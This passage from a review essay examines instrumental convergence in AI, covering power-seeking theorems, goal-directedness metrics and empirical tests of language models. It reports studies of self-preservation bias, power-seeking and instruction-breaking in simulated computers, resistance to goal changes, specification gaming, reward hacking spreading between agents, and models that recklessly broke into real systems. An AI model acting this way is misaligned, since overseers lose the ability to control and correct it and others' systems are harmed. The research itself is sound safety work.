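| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Finds one outcome worthless and the rest worth 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
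| Finds one outcome worth 1 and the rest worthless | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best outcome. We can't say which position an agent will choose unless we know something about its goals.

The problem mostly disappears if one option offers near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every expected utility maximiser would find this attractive unless it already expected to do very well or the attempt would mean giving up too much. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is more predictive for an AI system with a good chance of dominating the world than for one among many similarly powerful rivals. Noise also matters less in the first case, because a softmax chooser errs least when its options differ most in utility,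 and near-absolute power can offer the largest difference if the agent is reliable enough to use it.

All these results concern agents whose goals are random or unknown, but real systems get their goals from training. Thorstad's main objection to Turner and colleagues is based on this difference. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a robber's values, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more ways to rearrange the values so that they favour crime, but it hardly changes what the person is likely to do.

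Thorstad also shows how much the count depends on the way we describe the options. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent only counts sheep. It can move between these states but never leave the network. In the three-outcome example, if shutdown led to a choice among 98 dreams and staying on led to only two outcomes, an agent that valued one of the 100 at random would shut down 98% of the time. If the theorem predicts behaviour, then we could make AI systems safe by building them a Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would treat all the dreams as equivalent, we can infer little about its behaviour from the number of states, and the original argument about shutdown is much weaker.

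In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks the more basic question of what it means for survival or power to "promote" a goal. Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument needs an answer to this question, and considers whether existing philosophical accounts can supply one.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to extend the theorems to trained agents. As Thorstad explains, they assume that a trained agent behaves optimally in the situations it met during training, and that it is equally likely to have learned any reward function consistent with this. If a reward function favours shutdown in a new situation, its reward for shutdown can be swapped with that of a state the agent can keep returning to. Under the resulting reward function, an agent that gives enough weight to future rewards will avoid shutdown. The more such states there are, the less likely it is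 that the agent has learned to accept shutdown.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these reward functions are equally likely, because it implies that training has no influence on behaviour in new situations. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen an albino snake before. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to choose good reward functions, but think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. We can't determine how hard this is by counting arrangements of rewards, because the difficulty depends on which goals training tends to produce.

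## Observed goal pursuit in partly coherent models

The theorems about power apply to agents that pursue goals, and a coherence test can't show that a language model pursues any. A model could rank 500 outcomes without contradicting itself and never act to bring any of them about. Another could give cyclic answers about things unrelated to its task, such as kayaks and horses, and still work steadily on the task. We therefore need to measure goal pursuit separately to find out whether it goes together with coherence.

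### Inferring a goal from behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when that helps us predict its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a score in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. The score measures how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming it has a certain goal than by assuming it acts at random.

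In their example, a block of cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, with equal probability, and the mouse moves towards it 80% of the time. An observer who assumes no goal gives each direction a probability of 0.5. An observer who thinks the mouse wants the cheese can use the softmax rule, with a utility of 1 for getting it and −1 for missing it, and pick the sharpness β that best fits the mouse's behaviour. Here that is 0.69, which gives a probability of 0.8. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this observer gave to the mouse's actual move, minus the same average for the first observer:

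(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

The same calculation gives scores for other mice.

| Mouse | Reaches the cheese | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 100% | 0.69 |
| Usually goes to the cheese | 80% | 0.19 |
| Moves at random | 50% | 0 |
| Always goes left | 50% | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0% | 0.69 |

The mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but it scores zero because its behaviour doesn't depend on where the cheese is. The mouse that avoids the cheese gets the maximum score, because steering away from something counts as much as steering towards it. Noise lowers the score quickly. A success rate of 80% is more than halfway from chance to perfection but gives only 28% of the maximum score, so an agent with a definite goal can look fairly aimless.

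MacDermott and colleagues tested the score in a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal square while wind sometimes pushes it towards a cliff. As they replaced more of the agent's moves with random ones, its score fell towards zero. The score also fell when they enlarged the goal area, even though the agent still behaved optimally, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

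The result depends on which outcomes the observer considers. If an agent's "goal" can be its own sequence of actions, any agent that always responds to a situation in the same way gets the maximum score. This is the same problem as with the twitching creature. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative. The score can also be misleadingly low if the observer leaves out the outcome the agent cares about.

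One of their theorems, on instrumental goals, applies when an agent can influence a distant outcome only through some intermediate state. For example, an agent might be able to affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow. Such an agent scores at least as high for goals about the intermediate state as for goals about the distant one, so an observer can find signs of a long-range goal in short-range behaviour. But the theorem doesn't specify what the agent wants the intermediate state to be, so it doesn't imply that the agent wants more money or power tomorrow.

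*Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (Xu, Ngo and Soto, 2024) defines a measure of coherence that doesn't require the observer to guess a goal. It compares two ways of producing a policy. The first is to pick a reward function at random and then a policy that is optimal for it. The second is to pick any policy at random. A policy's coherence is its probability under the first method divided by its probability under the second.

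A simpler case than any in the study is an agent that can stay in its current room or move to the room next door. The two rooms always have different rewards.

| Policy | Random goal | Random policy | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle in the left room | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Settle in the right room | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Stay in whichever room it starts in | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Keep switching rooms | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

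Switching rooms forever resembles going round a money pump. Staying put is never the best policy when the two rooms have unequal rewards, because an agent that starts in the worse room should leave.

In larger worlds, Xu and colleagues estimated the ratio by training a classifier on an equal mixture of policies from the two sources. If the classifier gives a policy a probability q of having come from a reward function, the policy's coherence is q / (1 − q). They generated random worlds with ten states and four actions per state, in which the agent could always stay where it was. How often a policy stayed put was the best predictor of its source. Policies that were optimal for some reward stayed put less often and passed through states with more exits. Xu and colleagues take this as tentative support for the idea that coherent agents keep their options open.

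We can learn little about partial coherence from the experiment, though, because every policy in it was either optimal or random. Xu and colleagues suggest including policies that earn only a percentage of the best possible reward, but say this is impractical in most realistic settings. The pattern also depends on the structure of the world. When they made the effects of actions random, the optimal policies were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, which made them hard to tell from random ones. A follow-up post, *Measuring coherence and goal directedness in RL policies*, reports success with similar classifiers in OpenAI Gym, a standard set of simple environments.

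### Whether models use the ability they have

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tested language models directly in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They measured how much of its ability a model uses when someone gives it a goal:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

A weak model can therefore get a full score of 1 by doing its best.

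The models stacked imaginary blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10%. Everitt and colleagues also asked the models to estimate a block's height, and used the errors in those estimates to calculate how tall a tower each model should have been able to build. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model's measuring ability would let it average 16.8 cm and it actually averages 15.9 cm, it gains 0.9 cm over random choice out of a possible 1.8 cm, so its score is 0.5.

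Most of the eight models fell short of a full score on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then took only one. Encouraging a model to "really go for it" helped, but a large gap remained.

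The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly general trait. This trait is distinct from ability. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement of blocks, but when it also had to work out the arrangement, it did no better than the other models. Everitt and colleagues ran the tests in March and April 2025 and left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's responses, so newer agents may well score higher.

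A low score doesn't necessarily indicate incoherence. Everitt and colleagues note that training may have given models background goals, such as keeping answers short or finishing promptly. A perfectly coherent agent that cared about both the tower and brevity might also stop after one measurement. They add that many ethical principles require partial goal-directedness. For example, it's good to make money, but not by fraud.

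Behaviour alone can't always show whether an agent failed from lack of effort or lack of ability. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore also examined a model's internal state in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid with walls and had it move to a goal square one step at a time. Probes of its internal state recovered a rough map showing its own position and the goal's, and its moves broadly fitted that map. Its performance fell on larger and more crowded grids, but didn't change significantly when the researchers rotated or reflected them. In this one task, the model's beliefs, goal and actions seem to have fitted together reasonably well.

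When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time, so it can pursue a means to an end. But when the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another grid, where a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model picked it up in 67% of runs. A model that collects useful-looking objects may therefore be acting on an association with those objects rather than a plan, and an observer who saw only the locked-door runs could not tell which.

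Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, are more sceptical about inferring goals from behaviour. According to Arghal and colleagues' summary, Rajcic and Søgaard argue that such methods falter when goals are coarse or underspecified, when there is uncertainty, and when several agents are involved.

### Whether preferences affect effort

Everitt and colleagues gave the models a goal. The rankings that Mazeika and colleagues found raise the separate question of whether a model will work harder, unprompted, for an outcome it prefers.

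In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute had five frontier models compare 72 possible donation recipients in pairs. The rankings from these comparisons had correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 with rankings that the models wrote out directly. The comparison rankings also predicted which of two recipients a model would advise a user to support, with correlations of at least 0.94. That is not very surprising, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. More interestingly, the models were more likely to refuse to give advice when they ranked the recipients low.

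The rankings had much less effect on how well the models worked. Slama and colleagues gave the models reading-comprehension questions and told them that correct answers would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, but by less than one percentage point. One showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship. On longer tasks involving tools such as web search, the researchers found no significant effect, though they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

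Zhou and Ackerman (2026) focused on effort in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted a utility ranking to each of seven models, using the method of Mazeika and colleagues. The rankings predicted 94% of held-out choices, so by this standard the models were quite coherent. Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three language models compared the two entries without seeing which outcome each would fund.

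Zhou and Ackerman also compared other pairs of prompts to check that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges would detect the difference.

| First prompt | Second prompt | First entry wins |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred prize | Less preferred prize | 51.2% |
| Plea for maximum effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize | No prize | 40.5% |

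The 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any effect of the models' preferences was much smaller than the effect of asking them to try harder. Neither larger differences in utility nor letting the models reason before they wrote essays increased the effect. The models wrote no better with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than with nothing at stake.

An expected utility maximiser would respond to the prizes if effort lowered its utility. Suppose extra effort lowers its utility by 2 units and raises its chance of winning by 10 percentage points. The effort is then worthwhile for any prize worth more than 20 units, so better prizes should on average get better entries, unless the agent does its best every time. One objection is that developers train models to write well, so the quality of the entries may already have been at its ceiling.

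Zhou and Ackerman reply that the models had room to improve. The plea for effort had easily beaten the ordinary prompt, but entries for preferred prizes won only 48.6% of the time against that same prompt, which is no better than chance. The reply works well for three of the tasks, but the models had less room to improve in translation, where the plea won 61.8% of the time.

Some of the improvement from the plea came from greater length and rarer words, which the judges tended to like. The improvement therefore shows that the models could have pleased the judges more, but not necessarily that they had been holding back effort. However, a separate model also rated the essays' arguments as deeper and the translations as more fluent, so length doesn't explain all of the improvement.

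The models might also have ignored the prizes because they didn't believe in them. The harmful prizes are some evidence against this, since they appeared in the same kind of prompt and made the entries worse. However, training could have made a model averse to certain subjects, whether or not it thinks the prize is real.

Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for weak effects like these. Training in helpfulness may push a model to do good work for everyone, which hides the effect of its preferences. That effect might then appear where the training is weaker. Or the preferences may be associations the model learned from text and never have worked as goals. Zhou and Ackerman lean towards the second view and conclude that apparently misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. They didn't test the latest frontier models because of the cost.

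Both experiments on effort measure how well a model does a job, whereas power-seeking depends mostly on which actions an agent chooses. In Slama and colleagues' experiment, preferences did seem to affect one such choice, whether to refuse. But a model's choices in one setting may not carry over to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to standard one-off questions with their moves in strategic games. The answers implied more concern for a partner's payoff than the moves did, and much more concern for the environment. A coherent set of answers is therefore weak evidence of a goal that the model will pursue elsewhere.

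### Tests for instrumental goals

Researchers can study instrumental convergence more directly by giving a model a goal and checking whether it seeks resources or protects itself while pursuing it. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes He and colleagues' 2025 "paperclip maximizer" evaluation and similar work as focused on scenarios in which a model must choose between benefiting humans and benefiting itself.

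*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tests for instrumental convergence in versions of OLMo-3, an open model, saved at different points in its training. In one scenario, the model is helping to organise a climate conference, with the goal of maximum positive impact, and has access to the planning system and the attendee database. The model describes how it would handle the situation, and another model scores the answer from 0 to 1 for goals that nobody requested, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. This measures what a model writes about a hypothetical case, and the gap between preferences and effort is a reason not to assume it would act the same way.

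Other tests let the models act. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, 2026) put seven frontier models in charge of a simulated Linux computer for a total of 2,800 tasks and tested for self-preservation, growing autonomy, resource acquisition, changes to the environment and concealment. After correction for judging errors, the estimated rate of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5% across models.

The correction is important when rates are this low. Suppose a judge flags 5% of runs without power-seeking, 90% of runs with it, and 8% of a model's runs overall. A standard correction estimates the true rate as (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 3.5%. Without it, a model that never sought power would appear to do so in 5% of its runs.

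When Azarm explicitly prompted the models to seek power, the test detected it every time. The low rates therefore don't reflect a general inability to detect power-seeking, although spontaneous attempts could be subtler. Azarm found that specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the letter of a task but not its purpose, and resistance to changes in the model's goals were both more pronounced than power-seeking. Azarm treats this resistance as separate from power-seeking, but Bostrom's five convergent values include goal-content integrity, which means preserving one's current goals. The 5% figure may therefore understate instrumental convergence in Bostrom's sense.

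In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested ten models in situations where a model could break its instructions to do something more useful for certain goals. They ran 1,680 trials and scored them mainly by checking the state of the computer afterwards, so the results depend less on how someone reads a transcript. They also varied the monitoring, the clarity of the instructions, the stakes, and whether an honest route to the goal was open.

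Instrumental behaviour was rare but appeared in most of the models. Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of the cases, and three tasks accounted for 84.9%. We would expect a more even spread over models and tasks if the behaviour followed simply from having a goal. This suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on a model's training and the details of its situation.

No study seems to have measured both the decision-theoretic coherence of a set of models and how often the same models act to gain power. Mazeika and colleagues measured coherence and stated attitudes to power in the same models, but not whether the models acted on those attitudes. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) came close with a game in which, as Wang and colleagues describe it, a model earned points but faced a penalty, such as shutdown, if it earned the maximum. Slama and colleagues report that most models lacked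 a unified set of preferences. But the experiment used the trade-offs between points and penalties to test coherence, so it had no separate measure of power-seeking to compare with coherence.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias* connects the two ideas differently, using logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions to detect self-preservation. For instance, a model might recommend replacing an outdated system, but argue against it on the same facts when the model itself is the outdated system. Because this test treats self-preservation as a form of incoherence, it can't show whether more coherent models protect themselves more. An agent that openly valued its own survival would not be contradicting itself, because for that agent the two cases are different.

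Comparing existing coherence scores and power-seeking rates would not settle the question either. With seven models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level, and with ten, stronger than about 0.63. If two models supply two-thirds of the cases, any correlation will mostly describe those two. Researchers would also have to compare models of similar capability, because more capable models tend to be more coherent and may differ in power-seeking for other reasons.

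### Goals that come with the task

A model doesn't need a lasting ranking of outcomes to have a goal, because a prompt can supply the goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in their instructions and then exposed them to competing objectives. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens. All the models drifted somewhat, and drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns as the text got longer.

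Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases. The models handled evidence badly but still worked effectively towards their goals.

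Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) reports that agents which rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Their willingness to cheat seems more likely to depend on context than to come from a stable preference for doing whatever their supervisors allow. Agents with that preference should be deterred by seeing a cheat rejected, but this did little to prevent cheating. The cheating also carried over to new tasks, so a context can still affect an agent's behavior after the context has changed.

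These observations suggest that an agent can pursue a goal hard within one task without having preferences that are stable across contexts. Neither Anthropic nor Vaid tested this inference. If it is right, contradictions between an agent's answers in separate sessions are only weak evidence that the agent will be harmless within any one session, because resources and survival can be useful even for a short-lived goal.

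However, the incidents are only partial evidence for instrumental convergence, because breaking into systems was part of the assigned task, so the models didn't need to work out that access would be useful. The inference also assumes that the models' preferences vary across contexts about as much as those of other language models, which neither investigation measured.
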